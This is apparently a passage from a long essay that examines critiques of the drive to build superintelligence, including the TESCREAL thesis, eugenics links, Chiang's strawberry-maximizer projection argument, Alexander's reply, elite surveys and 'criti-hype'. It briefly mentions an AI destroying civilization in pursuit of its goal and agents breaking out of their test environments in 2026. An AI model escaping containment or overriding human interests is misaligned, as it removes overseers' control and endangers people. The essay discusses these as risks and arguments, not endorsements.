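Huxley connects transhumanism with eugenics. In his 1957 essay he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and from 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres sees the step from eugenics to transhumanism as a natural one, since anyone who thinks breeding or technology can produce the best possible humans may ask why they should stop at humans. Gebru found the link by starting with AGI. She read the first book on it, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, found that he wanted a "transhuman"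 machine, and went on to his cosmist writings. She had expected a subtle influence and was surprised to find what she calls a direct one.

The historical link through Huxley is sound. Whether transhumanism is a form of eugenics depends on how eugenics is defined. If the word covers any attempt to improve inherited traits, transhumanists who favor genetic enhancement qualify, but so do many parents who have embryos tested for a fatal disease. A narrower definition, which requires state coercion and the ranking of races, excludes transhumanists who want everyone to choose freely. Torres uses the broad meaning when they call transhumanism "eugenics on steroids", but much of the phrase's force comes from the narrow one.

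Gebru and Torres have separate evidence for the charge of prejudice. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres found the email and publicized it in 2023. Torres says Bostrom apologized for the slur without withdrawing the claim. In his apology, Bostrom repudiated the whole email and said it had never represented his views, but he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying he was not an expert. Other messages on the list ranked races by intelligence, according to Globaia, and some members worried that journalists might call the movement racist.

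Torres also quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom lists existential risks. One is that less intelligent people might have more children until humanity became a "less brainy but more fertile species". Eugenicists of Galton's time had the same fear. But Torres's quotation stops before Bostrom says that measured intelligence had been rising, that evolution works too slowly for the problem to matter, and that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose cleverer children. The full passage is rather good evidence of liberal eugenics, but weaker evidence of the older fear than Torres's essay makes it look.

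Cremer describes a more recent case, in which effective-altruist leaders tested a scoring system for members. Someone with an average IQ of 100 would lose points, and only people with IQs above 120 could gain them. This is a crude way to judge anyone, and it suggests that the leaders cared a great deal about IQ, but it isn't evidence of their views on race or heredity.

Building AGI doesn't involve breeding, so its likeliest connection to these ideas is the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it makes a being superior. In 2023 Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took a definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement signed by 52 academics. The statement defended mainstream IQ research during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked intelligence to class and race. The researchers probably just wanted a convenient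 definition, but the episode shows how ideas from the study of human differences can enter AI research unintentionally.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the thesis to the question of whom AI safety is supposed to protect. It draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thinkers took one kind of person as the model of the human. On this view, people who promise to save humanity picture a humanity that leaves out black and other marginalized people. Critics could test this claim about whose interests the plans serve by looking at who bears the burdens and who gets a say, whereas Huxley's presidency of a society doesn't settle it either way.

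### From the ideologies to the companies

Gebru and Torres infer that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They accept that many people in the industry have never heard of the ideologies, and Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google want profits. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provided the early money. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the movement's inherited prejudices lead to systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power".

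The inference is strong for DeepMind. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the term AGI to him, and Legg and Hassabis met their first large investor through Yudkowsky's conference. Wealthy effective altruists also provided much of Anthropic's early funding. It would be hard to write an honest history of either company without mentioning several of the seven ideologies.

There is less evidence about what the founders believe. Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" and shared a paper by Bostrom, saying it was likely the most important ever written. Altman wrote that "galaxies are indeed at risk" while questioning the longtermist label, and Torres cites a New York Times description of him as a product of the effective-altruist and rationalist communities. Torres counts Amodei as an early effective altruist inspired by Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. Anthropic's president,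 Daniela Amodei, has said she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", though the company had good reason to distance itself from the movement after Bankman-Fried's fraud.

These remarks show sympathy for parts of the bundle, but they don't show that any founder holds all seven views. The authors don't need to show that, because their definition of a "TESCREAList" is flexible. In the 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres first applies the word to someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and later to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition is much broader. Of the 128 ways to accept or reject each of seven ideologies, 64 involve accepting at least four, and 120 involve accepting at least two. Being "linked" to an ideology is also easier than endorsing it.

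Torres's later reply to critics sets a better test. To count, a person must believe that we ought to create posthumans, either by transforming ourselves or by building machines to succeed us. (Torres says that Gebru may not agree.) The test identifies a real belief, which anyone can check against what a person has said. Torres then asserts, without offering a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley holds it. One reader, who also offered no survey, replied that he would have guessed 5 to 10% of adults there and under 20% of technology workers.

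Torres argues that nobody can explain the race fully without mentioning all seven ideologies. Even if that is right, an ideology can belong in a full history without having made much difference, and these seven probably did more to start the race than to keep it going. Zuckerberg entered in 2025 with billions of dollars and a plan for smart glasses, and little that he has said connects him with them. A rival's success and the hope of profit seem enough to explain why he joined.

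### Objections and replies

Many critics object that the thesis lumps together people who disagree. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), one of the more measured sources of this objection, warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Brennan says Torres writes as if everyone who believes one of the seven ideas believes the rest, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

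Brennan also makes a generous case for the concept. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want elections and free speech, even though they seem to disagree about everything. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider needs a name for those assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it.

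Torres replies that they and Gebru have always said the groups were distinct, and blames the quarrels on "the narcissism of small differences". To illustrate this, Torres invents a Silicon Valley party where guests argue about whether superintelligence should share our values or replace us, though all of them want posthumans to colonize space. At the end, Torres provides a key matching the guests to real people, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The scene is a lively illustration of the thesis but weak evidence for it, because Torres invented the dialogue.

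The disagreement between alarmists and accelerationists is the hardest case for Torres. Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads the effective accelerationism movement. Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and doesn't mind if it replaces us. Yudkowsky wants to stop all work on it, but only until somebody knows how to give it good values. He has said he would accept the loss of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. Torres concludes that the two men's views are nearly identical except on the question of values.

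This is persuasive as intellectual history. Yudkowsky does want a posthuman future, which may surprise readers who know only his warnings. But the remaining difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about AI now, because Yudkowsky wants governments to close the laboratories that the other man wants to speed up. Many alarmists also have no posthuman hopes. Steve Bannon, who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, seems unlikely to have any.

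Some critics accuse Gebru and Torres of guilt by association, or even of inventing a conspiracy theory. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, made the conspiracy charge in 2023. Torres answers that Sennesh and Hughes wrote before the paper came out and relied on a few social media posts, and that the thesis describes open influence, not a secret plot. This answers the conspiracy charge fairly well, but the charge of guilt by association is harder to answer. Bostrom's email is evidence about Bostrom, and the replies to it are evidence about the Extropians of 1996, but neither is much evidence about an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2022. Globaia's list of funding even puts a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, though the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

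Torres concedes more on the complaint that "TESCREAL" is a slur, writing that this "isn't entirely inaccurate" because the authors coined the word for people they consider dangerous and often bigoted. A reader asked why they didn't use the existing word "transhumanism" and suggested that a new word was easier to load with bad associations. Andreessen adopted "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile in 2023 and later removed it.

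Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether the ideology is dangerous. Torres argues that people who expect a future paradise of astronomical value could justify almost any harm on the way to it. Torres cites Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than causing a vast enough number of people a barely noticeable eye irritation, and his willingness to risk nuclear war to stop AGI. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has little evidence that anyone has acted on these. Most people in the movement stop well before the logical end of their arguments. They call this "getting off the crazy train", though they find it hard to say why they get off where they do.

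Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years, and those who expect this need no special theory about future generations. This is right about many alarmists in 2026, who fear for themselves and their children. It is less convincing about the early donors, who gave when most experts thought the danger remote and who relied more on calculations about trillions of future lives. Brennan also points out that Torres themselves supports a moratorium on AI research, and asks how anyone would enforce one without threatening force.

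### What an origin can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Galton's own work shows why this is a mistake. He developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both committed eugenicists, built much of modern statistics. These methods work regardless of their origins, and scientists use them every day, including those who, like Gebru, measure racial bias in software.

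The strength of Good's argument likewise doesn't depend on Huxley's contact with eugenicists. To refute the argument, a critic has to attack a premise. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the influence of the seven ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment. That doesn't follow for intellectual legitimacy, at least, because whether a method for controlling an AI system works depends on the system rather than on the ideologies that influenced the research.

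The origin of a belief does matter when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. People often say that superintelligence must be close because the people building it think so. The strength of this argument depends on how much more likely the builders are to think so if it is true than if it is false. Suppose 90% of them would believe it if it were true, and 60% would believe it even if it were false, because they long to live forever. Their belief is then only one and a half times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong, so a listener who starts at 10% should move to about 14%. If longing would lead 80% of them to believe it whether or not it were true, the listener shouldn't move at all. Geraci's comparison gives a reason to discount some of the testimony, but it can't lower the probability below what the rest of the evidence supports.

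The discount should also be larger for Kurzweil than for Yudkowsky. Critics have histories too. Torres left the longtermist movement disillusioned, and Gebru says its adherents make it harder for her to do her job. Neither fact refutes the thesis, for the same reason that Huxley's career doesn't refute Good's argument.

Where an idea came from matters more for a goal than for a prediction. Whether we can build a machine that surpasses us doesn't depend on who first said so, but the claim that we ought to build one expresses a value, and people who learn that they absorbed that value from a movement they despise may reasonably reconsider it. They might still keep it, as people keep public health measures that eugenicists also supported. But Gebru and Torres have told an engineer who always took AGI as the field's obvious goal something useful if he learns from them that a small group of people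 chose that goal, and why.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument against AGI that does not depend on where its supporters got their ideas. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, and a system that can supposedly do anything has no defined job to test against. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarize research papers and solve mathematical problems, "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense. Evaluators have since learned to test general systems for particular dangers, so the claim that nobody can test them is too strong. But a list of known dangers is never complete, and the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 did things their developers had not planned for.

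## The critique that it reflects the position of its holders

Some critics think rich founders took the argument for superintelligence seriously, when many others were unmoved by it, because of who they are. Someone whose company grew faster than anyone expected, crushed its rivals and outpaced the law may find it easy to believe in a machine that does the same. These critics accept that the founders are sincere, but think they are mostly describing themselves when they describe superintelligence.

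### Chiang's argument

The best-known version of this critique comes from Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer whose work inspired the film *Arrival*. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with an example that Musk had given a magazine. An AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them. It eventually destroys civilization, without malice, because people are in the way of covering the planet with strawberry fields.

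Chiang wonders why technologists believe this when most people find it absurd. He thinks the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else can follow. He attributes the belief to technologists' familiarity with their own companies, which behave like the strawberry picker. A start-up tries to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors, with little regard for side effects. He gives the example of Uber, which got more drivers by persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducting the payments from their earnings.

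The machine Chiang describes can solve problems that defeat every human, but it never considers whether its plan is a good idea. He calls the ability to do so "insight" and says companies lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but the market rewards them for ignoring it. Nobody outside controls the machine. Forecasters of doom dismiss the suggestion of an off switch as a misunderstanding, which Chiang likens to an entrepreneur asking who is going to stop him.

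Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thinks their fear is probably genuine but shows only that they can't imagine moderation as a virtue. He worries more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He finds it ironic that people hope to give machines good goals when nobody managed to do so for Facebook.

The weak step in Chiang's argument concerns insight. A machine that wants only strawberries could ask whether its plan is a good idea and answer yes. Chiang assumes that the machine would come to see its goal as we do, a mistake the young Yudkowsky also made.

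### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang within a month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts that companies resemble the superintelligence people fear. Markets push relentlessly towards money, as evolution does towards offspring and politics towards votes, and all three neglect other things that people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, so in a sense the company does too, but it has no incentive to act on it. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be in much the same position.

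So he can't see why the resemblance should reassure anyone. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that stars work like fusion power plants and concludes that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. The reply is strong, because if organizations made up entirely of people with consciences can pursue profit in ways that harm everyone else, a machine without a conscience could presumably do something similar. Chiang's comparison supports the premise that ability doesn't guarantee good aims.

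Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts the diagnosis. Chiang is in effect accusing Silicon Valley as a whole of projection, or seeing your own faults in others to avoid noticing them in yourself. Alexander says amateur therapists make the same diagnosis when a patient fears that her husband hates their children. They decide that she must secretly hate the children herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. Alexander also objects that resemblances are very easy to find. As a parody, he suggests that physicists came up with black holes because star professors suck up all the money at their universities.

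He also disputes the history, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about AI before the tycoons did. The fear is older than both men. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of the "dominance of the machine". Neither Wiener nor Good ran a start-up, so projection can't explain where the idea came from, though it might explain why founders took to it decades later.

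Zuckerberg, whom Chiang himself discusses, is a counterexample to that smaller claim. Chiang considers whether technology companies spread the fear deliberately, to distract people from how they make money, but rejects this because Zuckerberg, who had a lot to gain from such a distraction, was complacent about AI. Yet Zuckerberg ran the company whose motto, "Move fast and break things", Chiang offers as a blueprint for the apocalypse. If ruthless founders see their own ruthlessness in machines, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened.

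Several of Alexander's readers thought that Chiang's real subject was capitalism and that Alexander had missed the point. They were partly right, although Chiang does say that the fears don't reflect a real threat. One reader suggested combining the worries about AI and capitalism, arguing that the most likely builders of a dangerous machine are companies that mainly want money, so society's failure to control companies is part of the danger. Many alarmists in 2026, who want governments to stop a race between companies, would agree.

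Alexander had complained that Chiang offered no argument about AI itself. Chiang offered one in 2021, in a New Yorker essay on why computers won't make themselves smarter. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his conclusion that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can translate itself into a faster version, but using that version to translate the same code again brings no further improvement. This doesn't show that AI research would also stop after one step, because human or artificial researchers, unlike a compiler, can have new ideas.

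### Companies as slow AIs

Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, made a similar comparison the same month in a talk to hackers in Leipzig. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls companies "very old, very slow AIs", on the grounds that they are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. He therefore claims that people invented artificial intelligence between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee.

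Bostrom's account of useful intermediate goals fits companies well. Whatever a company makes, it needs money to survive, so it pursues money even if nobody values money for its own sake. Stross describes Tesla as a battery maximizer and SpaceX as a maximizer of cargo in orbit, both serving to produce returns for shareholders. He finds it odd that Musk is so afraid of a paperclip maximizer when Musk owns several machines of the same type.

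Stross's longest example is the car. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers form a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. Governments have reduced some of this harm with rules on seat belts and crumple zones. But regulation fails when an industry's own people run the regulator, or when the technology changes too fast. The European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when many sites already had other ways to track their visitors. Uber had been operating for eight years when Europe's top court decided it was a taxi service.

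Stross doesn't expect human-like AI any time soon, and he dismisses the singularity. But he says the law would do even worse against true AIs, because they could change faster than any process run by people. Adherents could make almost the same argument.

The comparison has limits, most of which make machines look more dangerous than companies. A company can make decisions only as fast as its staff can think, and its staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to reporters, as Coxon did. Companies also die, and Stross notes that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 now. These weaknesses have helped people live with ruthless companies for centuries, and a capable machine might not have them.

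In *LLCs are slow AIs* (Boing Boing, 2017), Cory Doctorow agrees with Chiang and Stross but differs from Chiang on the psychology. Chiang thinks billionaires recognize their own attitude in the machine, whereas Doctorow thinks they fear the businesses they only "nominally command". Doctorow's explanation may better describe what running a company is like. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its staff and investors forced the board to take him back within days, and everybody involved learned how little they controlled the organization. But Altman had been writing about dangerous AI since at least 2015. Both explanations are guesses about what strangers think, and neither writer proposes a way to test them.

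### Growth and escape

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, is more interested in the founders' hopes. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he argues that they like these visions of the future because the visions turn every difficult problem into one that technology can solve, make the growth of their companies look like a moral duty, and promise a way past every limit, including death.

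Becker's targets include Jeff Bezos, who wants a trillion people to live in space partly because energy use can't keep growing on Earth. Becker objects that it can't keep growing forever in space either. If energy use grew 3% a year, it would double about every 23 years, and in a little over a thousand years humanity would need the Sun's entire output. Someone who has watched a company repeatedly double in size might easily overlook this limit.

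Becker's objection works against people who expect endless growth, but superintelligence requires only that machines far surpass humans before reaching a limit. His explanation also fits Bezos better than Yudkowsky, who has no growing company to justify and expects superintelligence to kill him.

Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, thinks the rich want to get away from everybody else. His book *Survival of the Richest* (2022) begins with a highly paid trip to a desert resort, where he expected to give a speech but instead met with five wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds. They asked him whether Alaska or New Zealand was the better place to sit out a disaster. When one of them, who had nearly finished building a bunker, asked how he could keep control of his guards once money was worthless, Rushkoff suggested treating them well now.

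Rushkoff uses "the Mindset" to describe the belief that people with enough money and technology can escape the harm they caused in getting rich. He includes plans to settle Mars or copy minds into computers in the same category. His story is weak evidence about superintelligence, because he doesn't name the five men and they were preparing for all sorts of disasters, including epidemics and social unrest. A bunker would also be little use against a hostile superintelligence, and Hassabis made the same point to Musk about Mars. Rushkoff's explanation fits people who hope to upload themselves much better than it fits alarmists, who think there is nowhere to escape to.

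### What the tech elite say

These critics rely mainly on anecdotes and the public remarks of a few famous men. Social scientists have tried to be more systematic, but billionaires rarely answer surveys. For *A class for itself*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached everyone on Forbes's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology and got one interview.

The researchers instead studied what these 100 people had published. The group was worth $1.08 trillion altogether, and 94 of them were men. Thirty had verified English-language Twitter accounts, from which the researchers collected 49,790 tweets to compare with the same number from a random sample of American users. They also analyzed the websites of 60 charitable foundations and 17 letters from signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth.

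A computer then counted words connected with particular ideas. Words to do with merit appeared in 4,633 of the elite's tweets and 2,267 of the ordinary users'. In their pledge letters, the technologists used religious words about half as often as other rich signatories did. This counts slightly against critics who call their beliefs a religion, though a person can long for immortality without using religious words. The technologists promised to make the world a better place about as often as other very rich people did.

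The finding about merit suggests an explanation that Chiang doesn't consider. People who believe that ability brought them to the top may find it natural that something far more able would end up above everyone. But the evidence for the finding is weaker than it looks. The researchers' list of merit words included "great", "value", "edge" and "plus", and "great" was one of the two words the elite used most. An executive can tweet that a product launch went great without expressing any view about who deserves to rise. A separate count of words about achievement showed a similar gap, but company heads also have more achievements to announce, which could explain it.

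Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge that publicity staff may have written some of the tweets. They reply that rich people outside technology can afford such staff too, yet the two groups' tweets differed systematically. Their software could tell the tech elite's tweets from ordinary ones about 80% of the time, though this may have been easy because the elite's tweets often named companies such as Tesla and Airbnb. None of these tests measured anyone's views on AI.

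Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed people slightly less wealthy than technology's richest figures. In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies and received 691 replies. They excluded 88 people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the rest were millionaires, and a typical respondent ran a company with up to about 100 employees.

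Chiang had described libertarianism as popular in Silicon Valley, but in the survey only 23.5% of the entrepreneurs agreed that government should do nothing except provide defense and police, compared with 43.8% of Democrats among the general public. The entrepreneurs wanted higher taxes on people earning more than a million dollars a year (83%) and universal healthcare even if it raised taxes (82%). Chiang was roughly right about their views on regulation, which mattered more to his argument. They disliked it about as much as Republican donors did. For example, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company.

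The same researchers also surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students already shared many of the entrepreneurs' views, while biology students did not. If students hold these views before they run a company, then running one can't fully explain them. The industry may attract people who already think this way. Both processes could also help explain belief in superintelligence, since Legg wrote his thesis on the subject before he had a company.

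The survey is nearly ten years old, and several prominent technologists have moved to the right since then. It also doesn't cover superintelligence. No published survey seems to cover whether the founders, investors and donors who make up the tech elite expect superintelligence, or what they think it would do. The closest may be a June 2023 poll of 119 chief executives from many industries by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale. Of these, 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, and 58% said that could never happen. The group included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the worry doesn't seem confined to Silicon Valley.

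### A community that trains its own experts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues offer a different social explanation, which concerns researchers more than billionaires. They describe how a person comes to hold these beliefs by imagining a computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds online forums on the future of AI, decides that reducing AI's risks is how she can do the most good, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums.

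Ahmed and her colleagues call the people she has joined an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Money helped the community grow quickly. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation set up a Future Fund, which paid for many of the community's organizations and projects until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year. By then members had jobs in companies, universities and policy groups, so they could keep influencing debates about AI without the fund.

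This explains how a small group's ideas could spread so far even if no billionaire was projecting. Every science recruits students, gives prizes and teaches newcomers what to read, so it doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. The important question is whether outsiders can correct the group's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

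The donors' share of the field's funding has also been shrinking. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programs. Officials may well have learned what to worry about from the community that the donors paid for, as a critic could object, but officials in several countries still had to find the case convincing enough to spend public money on it.

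### What researchers and the public think

If the fear of superintelligence came from being a rich founder, AI researchers in general should be much less afraid. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The middle estimate was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Still, 68% thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

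Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and Ahmed describes this kind of forecasting as one of the ways the safety community spreads its ideas. But the respondents were too numerous and scattered to be a Silicon Valley clique. In an earlier round, in 2016, researchers who had studied in North America, and so were closer to Silicon Valley's culture, were more sceptical. They expected such machines in 74 years, while those who had studied in Asia expected them in about 30.

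Founders do expect advanced AI sooner than most experts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and put the most likely date at around 2050 if it does arrive. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, and Altman's "few thousand days" would bring superintelligence by about 2035. Their definitions differ from the institute's, which requires AI to beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Perhaps success has made the founders overconfident. But they have also seen unreleased models that the panel hasn't, and the institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

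The public shares much of the fear. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and many respondents had probably never thought about the question before. Still, the gap between 64% and 5% is too large for wording alone to explain.

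Enthusiasm for AI is distributed very differently. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women shared that expectation. Social position therefore seems more closely related to hope about AI than to fear of it, which favors Becker's explanation over Chiang's. However, Pew asked about AI in general, and experts may be more hopeful partly because they know more about it.

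People's position may also affect what they want done about superintelligence. Most people who fear it can only hope that nobody builds it. Someone with a laboratory, or enough money to start one, can try to build it first and more safely, and successful people tend to be confident in their own abilities. Amodei and a worried schoolteacher could agree about the danger and still want different things, because only Amodei can expect any say in how superintelligence is built.

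## The critique that it serves business and authority

Amodei can expect a say in how superintelligence is built because investors have given his company billions of dollars. Some critics think talk of superintelligence helps people like him get both the money and the influence. Their criticism is about what the talk does for the people who use it, and doesn't depend on whether he believes what he says.

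### Five uses

The most obvious use of the idea is to raise money. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI announced it would raise up to $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, which valued the company at $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that no private technology start-up had ever raised so much at once, and that the stated purpose was research towards AGI, which nobody had built and which had no agreed definition. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion, so investors valued it at roughly 80 times a year's sales. They clearly expected enormous growth, but not necessarily AGI, since hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT and many more of them might start paying for it.

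Talk of superintelligence also attracts staff. When Sutskever and his partners announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they used the announcement partly as a job advertisement, offering recruits the chance to "help solve the most important technical challenge of our age". Leading AI researchers can earn a fortune at any of several companies, so offering a place in history as well as high pay can help a company recruit them.

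Altman's other company, Worldcoin, shows how talk of superintelligence can support a claim to authority over the future. Worldcoin scans people's eyes so they can prove online that they are human. In 2023 it said it would "provide the foundation for shared governance" in the age of AI. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman was helping to create a problem with one company and offering to solve it with another.

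Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023 is the usual example of how talk of superintelligence shapes regulation. He warned about the dangers of advanced AI and suggested a new agency to license the most capable systems, which would have included OpenAI's. He also asked senators to spare small companies and open-source projects. That counts against the idea that he wanted to shut out small rivals, though he risked little by asking while they were so far behind. Gary Marcus told the same hearing that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", but he wanted strict regulation too.

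The last use is to justify a race with China. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers. OpenAI said the project would "secure American leadership in AI". If losing to China is the greatest danger, delay is dangerous too, and people who ask for slower development or more consultation have to explain why they would risk losing.

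In all five cases, somebody who talked about very powerful AI had something to gain. But the investors, researchers and politicians who listened had other reasons to say yes, so the examples don't show how much difference the talk made.

### Criti-hype

Warnings about a technology can help the companies that sell it, just as promises can. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and so helps to advertise them. He complained that academics and journalists believed companies' boasts and merely presented them as frightening. He criticized *The Social Dilemma*, a film in which former technology workers warned that social networks could steer people's behavior with great precision, a belief that would help those networks sell advertising.

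Prospect applies the same thought to AI. It finds that "boosters" and "doomers" differ less than people suppose, because both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". Belsunces Gonçalves borrows a related term from another historian, David Brock: "wishful worries", or problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we actually have. For example, a company would rather discuss how to control a limitlessly intelligent machine than why its chatbot makes things up.

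Criti-hype is a fair charge only if the advertised powers are false or exaggerated. The physicists who warned in 1939 that uranium might make an enormous bomb were advertising the power of their own field, and they were right. Critics therefore can't use the term to settle whether superintelligence is possible, because they would need to know that already to tell whether a particular warning is criti-hype.

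### Two chief executives describe the future

Scholars who study how companies describe the future often use the term "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. It means a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. Once enough people share such a vision, they stop noticing that anyone chose it. Jasanoff and Kim used the term to compare countries. American officials promoted nuclear power under the slogan "Atoms for Peace", while in South Korea nuclear power became part of a vision of national development.

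Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, extends the idea to AI companies, which shape the public's expectations without having to answer to voters. Barkett compares Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), which is about ten times as long and much more hedged. Using critical discourse analysis, which studies closely how the wording of texts supports or hides relations of power, Barkett finds four moves that both men make.

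Barkett calls one of these moves self-exemption, in which the writer disowns the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could cure most diseases, double the human lifespan and bring about an "eternal 1991", by which he means a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy. The evidence that Altman makes this move is thinner. Barkett quotes his remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk but doesn't disown the role of prophet.

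Teleological naturalization means presenting AGI as the next stage of history, so that nobody seems to have decided to build it. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and says "the path to the Intelligence Age" lies ahead. He sums up decades of research, rivalry and investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei says humanity "was already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get us there faster. Barkett thinks this framing makes opponents look out of date in Altman's essay and almost immoral in Amodei's.

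But Altman doesn't treat a good outcome as inevitable. In the same essay he says that, without enough chips and energy, AI could become a tool for the rich that countries fight wars over. He proposes building a great deal of infrastructure. OpenAI was trying to pay for such infrastructure, so this argument serves his business more directly than his remarks about the Stone Age do.

Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a problem and at once making it part of the good news. On jobs, Altman writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and a lack of data, but still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years. Barkett thinks such figures are guesses that look like the results of a calculation.

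Implicit indispensability is a way of making a company seem essential without mentioning its business. Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and both use "we" in a way that can mean humanity or the company. Amodei ends by hoping to play "some small role in making it real". Barkett argues that a company doesn't have to call itself indispensable if it can describe a wonderful future that nobody could reach without it.

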